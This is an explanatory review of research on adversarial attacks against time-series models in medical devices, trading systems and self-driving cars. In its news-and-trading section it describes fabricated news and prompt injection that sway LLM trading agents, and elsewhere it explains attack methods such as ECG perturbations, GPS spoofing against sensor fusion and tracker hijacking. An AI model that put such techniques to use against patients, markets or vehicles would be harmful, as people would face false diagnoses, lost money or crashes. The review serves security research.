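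*ECGadv* (2019) shuffled 12 original ECG traces together with 36 altered versions and asked cardiologists to diagnose each one. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. A doctor who reviewed the trace would probably correct the network's error, but doctors cannot review the millions of traces that consumer devices may produce in a week.

Transformers, a newer type of network used in language models, are also vulnerable. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a transformer that classifies ECGs. Projected gradient descent produced the wrong label they had chosen in 94.6% of cases, compared with 9.3% for random changes of the same maximum size. This is strong evidence that the direction of the changes matters more than their size. It is weaker evidence that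 such attacks would go unnoticed, because each sample could change by up to 10% of the trace's full range. On a trace spanning 1.5 mV, that is 0.15 mV, more than the height of some of the smaller waves in a heartbeat. The researchers also devised an attack that keeps the software's explanation of its answer plausible, which could mislead a doctor who relies on that explanation.

How realistic these experiments are depends on the attacker's motive. In *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), Han and colleagues mention people who might alter ECGs to support an insurance claim or bias a clinical trial. Such a person may already have the stored file and can edit it directly, so for fraud the laboratory experiment closely resembles the real attack. The researchers urge care where someone has an incentive to cause a misreading.

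The researchers acknowledge that attacking a live monitor is harder, according to the Medical Xpress article *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). The monitor's filters remove some changes, and *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) adds that an attacker's hardware cannot place a change at an exact point in the trace.

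### Frequencies that a device has to keep

Filters offer less protection against an attacker who plans for them. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) reports tests on recorded spoken commands. Ordinary attacks added high frequencies absent from the original signal, and a filter that blocks high frequencies removed them fairly easily. An attack designed to match the signal's own frequencies was much harder to remove. A medical device therefore needs a model that withstands changes in the frequencies the device has to keep.

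In *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, Tiwari attacked networks that classify heartbeats from ECG and networks that detect epileptic seizures from EEG (electroencephalography, a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity). Slow changes, between 0 and 5 hertz (cycles per second), appear to do the most damage to both. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 hertz, which holds much of the heartbeat's main spike, made the ECG networks significantly more robust. The EEG networks remained sensitive to slow waves even when the attack was held to strict frequency limits.

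A filter cannot simply discard these slow frequencies, because they help form the gentler waves between the spikes in an ECG, and slow waves in an EEG can indicate sleep or disease. Tiwari also found that classes with few examples were easier to attack. An unusual heartbeat may be what a monitor is meant to catch, so a single robust accuracy figure for all heartbeats could hide the most serious weakness.

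An earlier EEG study, *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), attacks models that estimate a number from brain signals instead of choosing a label. In the example it analyses, the changes had most of their energy between 3 and 10 hertz, a slightly different band from the one in the thesis. This is compatible with the thesis, since the tasks differ and the band where an attack puts most of its energy may not be the one where each unit of energy does most harm. The average frequency content of the altered recordings looked the same as that of the originals, so a check on that average might miss the attack.

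*SCAR* (2025) describes an ECG attack that keeps its changes below 15 hertz. The researchers did not aim for a particular wrong diagnosis, yet 90.2% of the successful attacks made the model report a heart attack. They attribute this to ST elevation, a raised stretch of the trace after the main spike, which was the easiest way to cause an error. ST elevation is also a standard sign of a real heart attack, so a cardiologist who saw it might well agree with the model.

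In that case the attack is closer to forged evidence than to an adversarial example, because the model's output is reasonable for the false trace it was given. Training the model to ignore such changes could make it miss real heart attacks. The better protection is to verify where the trace came from and that nobody has altered it since.

### Forecasts

Some medical devices need forecasts, such as a patient's glucose level in half an hour. Forecasters in many fields have begun to use time-series foundation models, which are large networks that are trained on data from many sources and can predict a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity use, weather and sales.

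The table gives the error the attacks added, as a multiple of each model's ordinary error, on the least and most affected datasets. A value of 1 means the error doubled. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent. In the black-box attack, the attacker tried changes one at a time and kept those that helped.

| Model | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
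| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

The models differed greatly in how they responded to attack. In the worst case, TimesFM's error rose to about 50 times its usual level, while UniTS barely reacted to the black-box attack. The choice of model could matter as much as any later defence. Zhang and colleagues warn that such multiples can look alarming when the usual error is tiny. Their attacks were also allowed to make large changes. For a series with a variance of 1, each altered reading could move by between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full one.

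The black-box attack damaged TimeMoE more than the white-box attack did on all eight datasets, although the black-box attacker knew less about the model. The researchers think the model's internal switching between specialised parts disrupts the gradient that the white-box attack follows. A tester who used only the white-box attack, projected gradient descent, would have overestimated the model's robustness.

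The most recent readings were the most sensitive, which helps an attacker working in real time. A longer history improved ordinary forecasts but gave the attacker more readings to alter. When the researchers extended the history from 128 to 512 readings and let the attacker alter half of them, the error under the white-box attack grew more than sevenfold.

An attacker can also steer a forecast towards a chosen value. In *Fre-CW*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to push forecasts about 10% above the true values. On weather data with one common model, their attack cut the average gap between the forecast and the false target from 0.216 to 0.086. They label four of their six datasets "Health", but these contain electricity transformer readings. In the study of foundation models, the closest dataset to medical data is a count of births in the United States. Neither study shows how well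 a model would forecast a patient's condition under attack.

The live attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues has the same limitation, since it used household electricity data. Their factor of 2.42 also compares an attack at selected moments with one that was not selectively timed, rather than an attacked forecast with a clean one. On one dataset, selecting the moments raised the error 2.17-fold when the attacker could make only small changes, but by only 8% when the limit on changes was three times as large, so timing mattered less when the attacker could make bigger changes. Forecasts at the selected moments are probably poor even without an attack, so the researchers would have to report the clean error there to isolate the attack's effect.

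### False glucose readings and insulin doses

Of these experiments, glucose forecasting comes closest to a device that acts on a patient. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan et al., 2024) examines a commercial app that recommends insulin doses. The app receives glucose readings over Bluetooth, and a model in the cloud forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The researchers identified known Bluetooth weaknesses that could let an attacker intercept and change the readings. An attacker who could also read meal times and past doses from the phone could make the false readings more convincing. Because the app's maker does not disclose its algorithm, the researchers attacked a published forecasting network instead.

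They also reviewed 20 FDA-approved devices that use machine learning and found published attacks on most of the types of algorithm they use. The researchers did not attack the devices, and sometimes had to infer the algorithm from the device's task. The review is therefore a guide to what manufacturers should test, and the researchers caution that it does not establish that any of the devices is vulnerable.

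In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) extended the glucose experiment from 6 patients to 12. They used OhioT1DM, a public dataset with about eight weeks of readings per patient, taken every five minutes. The attacker tries to make the network forecast high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low, so that the app recommends too much insulin. When the original six patients had normal glucose, the attack succeeded 67.4% to 100% of the time during fasting and 44.2% to 97.9% of the time after meals, depending on the patient.

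The attacker could make large changes, replacing a reading with any value from 125 to 499 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the patient was fasting, or from 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal. The researchers count glucose above these lower limits as high. If a very simple program forecast no change from the latest reading, a falsely high reading would produce a falsely high forecast, and the attack would succeed every time. A high success rate may therefore show only that the network relies on its input, as it must to make a forecast.

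The differences between patients are more informative than the average. The researchers placed 3 of the 12 patients in a less vulnerable group, and two of those three each had the highest ratio of normal to abnormal readings in their set of six. A manufacturer that reported only the average would hide how vulnerable some patients are.

The success rate is also a poor guide to how much the insulin dose would change. Suppose, hypothetically, that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. After a meal, pushing the forecast from 179 to 181 counts as a success but would add only 0.05 units to a correction dose. Pushing it from 100 to 300 would add 5 units, which could be fatal. Elnawawy and colleagues calculate a risk score that gives larger errors more weight, but they had no specialists to set the weights, so they chose them themselves. Their experiment ends at the forecast,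 whereas in the system they describe, the app still has to calculate a dose and the patient has to approve it before the pump delivers any insulin.

*ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on the doses chosen by a neural-network controller in a closed-loop model of an insulin delivery system. The controller calculates the next dose from the last 37 glucose readings and 37 insulin amounts, about three hours of data. The attacker looks for changes that make the controller repeatedly choose a dose just below the permitted maximum. A cap on each dose would not stop this attack, so the device would also need a limit on the total dose over several hours.

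An attacker can also mislead such a controller without falsifying its readings. *GlucOS* (2024), a security design for automated insulin delivery, assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor or the pump. It considers an attacker who serves the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, for instance in a restaurant. The meal changes the patient's actual glucose, and the resulting readings influence the insulin commands. Encryption and authentication would not prevent this, because the readings are genuine.

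## Experiments on market data and simulated trading

Anyone with a brokerage account can place orders that mislead a rival's model, so the attacker doesn't need to break into a system, just as an attacker who serves a diabetic patient a calculated meal doesn't. The obstacles are mostly economic. Each order ties up money and may lose it, is visible to every participant, and can move the price at which the attacker later has to trade. The United States also bans order spoofing.

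The spread in an order book is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price. Orders at the same price normally trade in order of arrival, and an order away from the best price may wait a long time.

### Attacks made of orders

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) measured how far added orders could mislead a price model. The researchers used Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For every hundredth of a second, they averaged the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighting each by the number of shares on offer. The models took in one minute of these averages, or 6,000 values, and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They were right 34% to 37% of the time,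 compared with about a third for guessing. This edge is small, but the researchers note that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points.

The attacker could add orders for whole numbers of shares at the 20 listed prices and commit at most $100,000. A simulator kept each added order in the book until the records showed a trade at that price, then treated the order as filled. For comparison, the researchers also placed random orders worth over $2 million. The table gives accuracy on the least and most expensive of the three stocks.

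| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Optimised orders | Average capital for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, feedforward network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feedforward network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
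| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

On Ford stock, the feedforward network did far worse than guessing under attack, although the added orders made up only 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them were traded, so the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that order attacks work only on stocks with low trading volume, because a busy order book can change completely before the attacker has finished. Goldblum and colleagues inserted their orders into a historical record, so their results cannot show how much speed matters.

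The accuracy figures above show that the models are fragile, but no real trader could carry out the attack. As Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge, it requires knowing the victim's model, the correct answer and the whole minute of market data in advance. They therefore also tested a universal perturbation, a single change computed from old data that an attacker can apply to future inputs. They computed this perturbation, a fixed schedule of orders, on one model and tried it on others with new Ford data.

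A schedule of orders computed on the feedforward network made the LSTM switch to the attacker's chosen answer in 40% of the cases where it had correctly given a different one. The added orders made up 0.8% of the order book. The LSTM had seemed the most robust model in the first test, probably because its gradients were a poor guide for the attacker, as TimeMoE's seem to have been in the forecasting experiments. Some of the computed orders also resembled known spoofing patterns, although the researchers had not programmed those patterns in.

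The 40% figure is probably too high for live trading because the researchers lined up the schedule with the exact minute of data the model took in. A deployed model would normally use a sliding window, so the same orders would fall at a different point in each window.

### Cost against profit

Goldblum and colleagues estimate that misleading the model costs the attacker less than a dollar per attack on average, before fees. To profit, the attacker must also hold shares whose price will change when the model reacts.

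Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker buys 10,000 shares of a stock, places misleading orders to get a victim to buy, and then sells the shares. With a one-cent spread, the round trip costs $100. Other traders fill some of the misleading orders, which costs the attacker another $20 on average. The attack works 40% of the time, and when it does, the victim's buying raises the price by one cent, which adds $100 to the attacker's sale proceeds. The expected gain is $40 and the cost is $120, so each attempt loses $80 on average.

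To break even, the attacker would need the price to rise by three cents, or a third of a percent, because of one misled model. Holding more shares hardly helps, since the cost of the spread grows in step with the gain. But a trader who had to buy and sell those shares anyway would not count the $100 as an extra cost, and would come out $20 ahead. The attack would also pay better if many firms' models reacted in the same way. (The example leaves out fines and the chance of getting caught.)

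### False prices in the data feed

An attacker who controls a trader's data feed avoids these market costs. Nehemya and colleagues assumed that a hacker or a dishonest broker alters the prices sent to a trading program. Such an attacker places no orders and does not change the public price, but needs a break-in or an insider.

The researchers trained three neural networks on one-minute price records of large US companies. Each network used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later, and was right about two-thirds of the time. They then computed universal perturbations from 120 samples from three days in January 2018 and tested them on data from the following six weeks. The perturbations averaged about 0.02% of the price, or roughly four cents on a $141 stock.

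The test cases were split evenly between real rises and real falls. With the perturbation added, the networks predicted a rise in about 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the stock's price. Random changes of the same size flipped 16% to 18% of predictions, but in both directions, so the share of predicted rises barely changed. Random changes therefore don't give an attacker the control over direction needed to cause a particular trade.

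A perturbation computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% on IBM and Apple shares. These rates probably overstate the danger to an unrelated firm, because all three networks shared the code that prepares the data. They are more relevant to amateurs who build on the same open-source program.

Retraining a network on altered data reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on genuine data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues concluded that retraining does not suit trading. They suggest comparing prices from several brokers. This exploits the attack's main weakness, which is that the true price is public. The drawbacks are the cost of extra feeds and false mismatches when one feed lags another.

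Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacked forecasts over a longer period, made by N-HiTS, a neural network that uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on 360 stocks from the S&P 500 index and then, with full knowledge of the network, altered the stored prices of other stocks by up to 2% of each stock's median price. The aim was to change the forecast's slope, since a buyer cares whether a stock appears to be heading up or down. In earlier attacks, the aim was mostly to make the forecast as wrong as possible.

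One version of the attack doubled the average slope between the first and last points of the forecast, from 0.034 to 0.068 in price units per day, while the average error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26. A standard attack designed to maximize error raised the average error to 3.38 but left the slope almost unchanged. A test that reports only average error could therefore pass a model even though an attacker can change the slope of its forecasts.

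Luszczynski also trained a second network to tell altered prices from real ones. It was right 52% of the time for this attack, when guessing would give 50%. However, anyone could detect a 2% change to a large company's closing price by looking the price up elsewhere. The experiment covered one forecasting model and did not include adversarial training or a test of whether anyone would make or lose money.

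The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) reviews studies of attacks on price and transaction data and finds no effective detection or defence in them.

*RobustFTS* is a recent attempt to fill that gap. It adds noise in proportion to market volatility, trains on altered prices that stay within realistic bounds, and raises an alarm when models of different designs disagree. According to its abstract, the defence raises the "robust prediction rate" from 12.4% to 73.2%.

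The abstract does not define the 73.2% rate. Because a price forecast is a number, the rate would rise with the size of error that still counts as correct. The abstract also leaves adaptive attacks, those designed to beat the defence, to further study, so the rate does not indicate how the defence would fare against an attacker who knows about it.

The alarm detected 89.4% of attacks and went off for 5% of genuine inputs. For a model that makes one prediction a minute, that is about 20 false alarms in a 390-minute US trading day. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, a firm would investigate about 560 false alarms for each attack it detected.

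*RobustFTS* also found that two foundation models, Lag-Llama and TimeGPT, were 18 to 21 percentage points more vulnerable than networks built for the task. That gap may not hold for other foundation models, since Zhang and colleagues found large differences among the six they attacked.

### Tweets, headlines and language-model traders

Many trading models use text as well as prices, and text is easier for an attacker to manipulate. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three networks that predict a stock's direction from past prices and tweets. The attacker could not edit other people's tweets but could quote one with a single word replaced by a near-synonym. The better of two attack methods reversed 16% to 20% of previously correct predictions, compared with 5% to 12% for random replacements.

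In a simulation that began with $10,000 and lasted about two years, the attack cost the investor an extra $3,200. The reported figures imply that the portfolio lost about a quarter of its value even without the attack, so few investors would have kept using the model.

Newer systems pass the news to a large language model. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways a human reader would not see. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changing a single day's headlines lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at most.

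*AutoRedTrader* (2026) generated misleading financial news and refined it using the trading program's reactions. Ren and colleagues report that 69% of these items reached the program's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The attack was less effective when the program could check the news against past prices.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, studied a weaker attacker who can only post in public. Their main target was a simple trading program that used the language model GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. Fabricated information changed 62% of its decisions, while prompt injection, in which the text tells the model to ignore its instructions, changed 14%. With no attack, the program repeated its original decision in all 150 trials.

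The program judged news partly by how credible it looked. Removing surface signs of credibility from one false claim, without changing the claim itself, reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that blocked news with those signs would also block true reports.

GPT-5, the more capable model, was no more robust than GPT-4o on five of the strongest attacks, changing its decision in 45% of cases compared with 44%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every false item labelled as adversarial, but 46% of the same items worked when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Real attackers do not label their posts, so testing with labelled items can make an unsafe model look safe. These results may not apply to the stronger models released since.

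How the models worked together made a larger difference. When three analyst models reported to a fourth that combined their views, the attack changed 9% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single model. When the analysts debated one another instead, it changed 74%. Wang and Saxena did not design an attack specifically for the most robust arrangement, so 9% may be too optimistic.

Another experiment was a two-month backtest, which replays a trading strategy on historical prices. The program had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000, and each false news item drove it to trade about $16,000 of stock. The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they lost money depended on the market. Repeated false good news left the program $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost it $309.

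The attacker's finances differ from those in the order-book example because a post costs less than a cent. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate that one forced trade in a thinly traded stock would move the price enough to cost the victim $5 to $20. An attacker with money and a broker might capture about $10 of that. If 1,000 programs followed the same news, the attacker could make about $10,000 before trading costs, but nobody knows how many programs would react to the same post.

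Following a fixed sequence of steps may limit a trading program's losses even when it treats fake news as genuine. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one October of trading in about 100 large US stocks. A program that chose its own steps returned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news. A program with a fixed sequence of steps returned 5.83% with fake news, and its largest fall was only 0.99%. Yan and colleagues credit the fixed sequence with limiting the damage, but the published comparison includes no run of that program with genuine news. It had also invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the other program, which may be why its losses were smaller.

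Checking the source of a news story would address the problem more directly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems and reports that none both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage.

### Replayed markets and secret models

A backtest replays past trading, so the other traders do not respond to the attacker. It therefore cannot show whether real traders would recognise a false signal and trade against it, which would shrink the attack's effect, or follow it, which would increase the effect. The *TradeTrap* results also leave out fees and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price they get.

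A simulated market can include reactions to trades, but only those its designer builds in. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) used a simulated order book to show that an attacker can make adversarial changes through trades and harm some participants. Miot describes the market as a toy model, so the experiment is evidence that such attacks are possible but provides little information about their size.

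Language models also complicate these experiments because their training data may include market outcomes from the test period. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which language-model traders' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% when the models were tested on periods after their training data ended. If this problem inflates a program's normal profits, it may also inflate the loss that researchers attribute to an attack.

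The largest uncertainty concerns the models that firms use, which they keep secret. Researchers therefore build substitutes, and Goldblum and colleagues say theirs were not meant to match the best private systems. A real firm may combine many models and cap the size of each trade, which would weaken an attack on any one model. Secrecy also hinders attackers, although the transfer results suggest it is not a complete defence. To measure how vulnerable these systems are, the firms, or a supervisor with access to their models, would have to test them.

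## Experiments with physical sensors and vehicles

Carmakers, like trading firms, keep their models secret, but anyone can rent a car, put an altered sign in front of it and watch what the dashboard displays. In such a test, the attack faces obstacles that experiments on recorded data leave out.

A program that alters a recording can set every number exactly, but a physical attacker has to change something in the world, such as a sign, a radio signal or a reflection. The change then passes through the air, the sensor and the sensor's filters before it reaches the model, and distance, sunlight and viewing angle can distort it. Because the vehicle is moving, the change also has to keep working from slightly different positions, often for dozens of readings in a row.

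Some computed attacks have no obvious physical equivalent. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes an attack on radar systems that recognise hand gestures. It changes only the padding, the filler at the edges of the input that contains no part of the gesture. A person standing in front of the radar would have no easy way to change this padding.

The survey scored the realism of each study's threat model from 1 to 3, and the average was 1.7. It reports success rates of 85% to 98% for attacks computed in software. It found hardware tests only for radar and for systems that sense movement from WiFi signals, with success rates of 70% to 97%. The two ranges come from different systems, so they do not show how much less effective an attack becomes when it passes through a sensor.

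### Doctored signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for making stickers that hide a sign from a camera, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Because the cars' software was secret, the researchers computed the sticker patterns on public substitute models. A person then drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather.

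The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model. Two worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested academic models. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car. One used a method that had carried over to other models less than 20% of the time in its original tests. A low average success rate across cars therefore does not show that every car model is safe.

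By contrast, the earlier paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. One of the three methods that Wang and colleagues reproduced had also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars they tested, so success on one car is a poor guide to success on another.

Three of the four cars turned out to remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. The three cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To plant a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the attack has the same chance *p* of success in each of *m* short periods, the overall chances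 are:

hiding a sign: *p*^*m*

planting a sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

Hiding a sign must work in every period, whereas planting a false one needs to work only once. If each attempt has a 50% chance in each of five periods, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three hiding methods, with full knowledge of the model under attack. Average success over all video frames fell from between 47.5% and 87.1% to between 5.2% and 45.1% when they allowed for memory. They did not test false signs against the commercial cars.

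The formula treats the periods as independent, but they are not, because the car sees the same sticker in much the same light throughout. The all-or-nothing results on the real cars also suggest that success is correlated from one period to the next. Memory may therefore change the odds less than the formula implies.

Memory also does not explain the pattern across the cars, since the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The test speed of 5 mph favoured the cars with memory. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to recognise the sign. Hiding a sign could therefore be easier on a real road, where cars travel faster.

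The test measured what the dashboard displayed. It did not show a car driving itself through a stop sign.

### Trackers and false movement

A driving system also has to follow moving objects. A detector draws a box around each car in each video frame, and a tracker links the boxes into a path and estimates the car's speed. Because detectors make mistakes, the tracker waits before adding a new object or dropping an old one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings for video at 30 frames a second, under which the tracker adds an object after 6 frames and drops it after 60 frames without a detection.

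This memory protects against an attack that only makes a car disappear, because the attack has to work for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that such an attack would need a success rate above 98% per frame. Even that may be too low, because if frames were independent, an attack that worked on 98.3% of them would succeed on 60 in a row only about 36% of the time.

They therefore designed an attack that uses the tracker's memory. It replaces the box around a car with one slightly to the side, so the tracker calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the tracker can keep following this imaginary car for up to two seconds. It also takes a fifth of a second to register the real car as a new object. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels about 22 metres in two seconds and about 2 metres in a fifth of a second. An imaginary car that cuts in front can therefore last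 much longer than the tracker's failure to register a real one.

On 20 recorded clips, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it altered three consecutive frames, compared with at most 25% of the time for an attack that only hid the car. The experiment was entirely digital, and the near-perfect rate assumes that the attack has already fooled the detector in all three frames. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) repeated the method without that assumption, and it succeeded 8.3% of the time against one detector and 24.8% against three others.

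Ma and colleagues then built a stronger version and tested it physically. They printed patterned patches, fixed them to the back of a car and filmed the car inside and on top of a parking structure. They ran the video through the detector and tracker from Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

The attack succeeded in 31 of 40 clips (77.5%). The digital version averaged 98.1% across 16 combinations of detector and tracker, but 95% for the Apollo pair alone, so 17.5 percentage points is the fairer estimate of the drop in success rate. The attack succeeded in 17 of 20 clips in bright light and 14 of 20 in the dimmer interior, a difference that could easily be chance.

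To simulate the consequences for driving, the researchers modelled the false tracks on the filmed results and fed them to Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91.3% of runs with an imaginary obstacle and crashed in 71.3% of runs in which the tracker wrongly placed a real obstacle outside the car's path, an average of 81.3%. If every simulated run began with a successful deception, a printed patch would lead to a dangerous outcome about 63% of the time (0.775 × 0.813).

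*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) uses crafted movement to confuse the identities of tracked objects and includes real-world experiments.

### Predictions of where a car will go

The tracker passes its paths to the prediction model. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) imagined an attacker who drives near a self-driving car along a path computed to mislead it. They altered recorded paths from three public datasets by up to a metre, keeping speeds and accelerations within the range of normal driving.

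The attacks raised the average error across three prediction models by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average error in a chosen direction was more than half a lane's width, which could make a car going straight appear to be changing lanes. An attacker without access to a model's internals did about as well as one with full knowledge, probably because a path has only two dimensions to search.

On one dataset, 53.6% of attacks on a single prediction caused a deviation of more than half a lane's width, but only 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every prediction for three seconds. A planner that waits for several consistent predictions before it brakes might therefore resist many of these attacks, though it would also react later to real lane changes.

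In one case, the false prediction called for braking at 12 metres per second squared, harder than most road cars can brake. The researchers reproduced the attack on Apollo in a simulator. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle motion to keep the attacker's path realistic. The attack raised prediction error by more than 50% and made a simulated car leave the road or hit other vehicles.

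In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a parked car to mislead a self-driving vehicle. Ordinary objects placed around the parked car add points to the lidar scan, so the software misjudges the car's position and heading. The prediction model then predicts that the car is about to pull out. The researchers chose a parked car over one driven along a computed path because a person can hardly follow such a path exactly, and the path works only if the victim drives at the expected speed.

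Researchers built a test vehicle with a real lidar and drove it past a parked car with pieces of cardboard around it. They fed the lidar data to the driving software afterwards, so the software was not controlling the vehicle during the run. The attack counted as successful if the vehicle's planned path changed by more than a metre on average. It succeeded in 18 of 20 runs at 10 km/h or less, while cardboard in random places never succeeded.

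The attack became less reliable when the vehicle or the objects were slightly out of position. When the vehicle drove a metre off its expected line, the attack succeeded in two of five runs on one side and three of five on the other. These samples are very small, but they suggest that ordinary variation in traffic would make many of the attacker's attempts fail.

On recorded data, Lou and colleagues report a "collision rate" of up to 63%, the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path. A crossing is a reason to brake or swerve, and the real parked car never moves, so the figure does not mean that 63% of attacks would end in a crash. The rate was at most 31% when they attacked a prediction model that they had not used to choose the positions.

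### False satellite signals and sensor fusion

A self-driving car must determine its position to within centimetres, usually by combining several sources. Apollo uses satellite fixes, an inertial unit and lidar scans matched to a detailed map. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) tested a common assumption among engineers that such sensor fusion would defeat signal spoofing because a single false source could not override the others.

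Apollo combines its sources with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from its motion, then moves the estimate part of the way towards each new measurement. In one dimension:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The weight *K* is near 0 when the filter relies mostly on its prediction and near 1 when it relies mostly on the measurement. If *K* is 0.05, a false satellite fix 1 metre too far to the right moves the estimate by 5 centimetres, and the next few lidar positions correct the error. The same fix moves the estimate by half a metre if *K* is 0.5. The filter also discards any measurement that is implausibly far from its prediction.

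These safeguards usually work. On artificial data without noise, the worst sequence of false fixes that the researchers could find moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres in ten seconds. In 76% of the ten-second periods they examined from a real four-minute recording, the worst sequence moved the estimate by less than the 90 centimetres needed to leave a local road. In 14% of the periods, however, the error exceeded 2 metres.

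In those periods, mainly because of noisy measurements, the filter assigned more uncertainty to the lidar position and to its own estimate. It therefore gave the satellite fixes more weight, and the estimate began to drift. Eventually the correct lidar positions were so far from the estimate that the filter's rule for excluding bad measurements began rejecting them, so they no longer corrected the false position. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

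The car then steers by the false estimate and goes off course, just as an insulin controller gives the patient the wrong dose when its sensor is wrong. If the estimate drifts to the right, the car steers left.

The researchers designed an attack that looks for a period of uncertainty and exploits it, and they tested it on six recordings. Given two minutes and the best settings for each recording, it caused an error large enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. A real attacker would not know the best settings in advance, so the average rates with settings chosen on other recordings, 84.2% and 80.7%, are better estimates of the threat.

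The researchers added false satellite position fixes to recorded data instead of transmitting a false signal. They had no suitable map for five of the six recordings, so they substituted perfect lidar positions, which should make the attack harder. The attack's success on one recording barely changed when they also calculated how Apollo's steering would respond. In two simulated scenes, the car hit a barrier or a stop sign. Cost and the law on satellite signals ruled out a test on a real self-driving car. Other researchers have deceived the receivers in phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars, so the missing evidence is a test of a transmitted false signal against a working fusion system.

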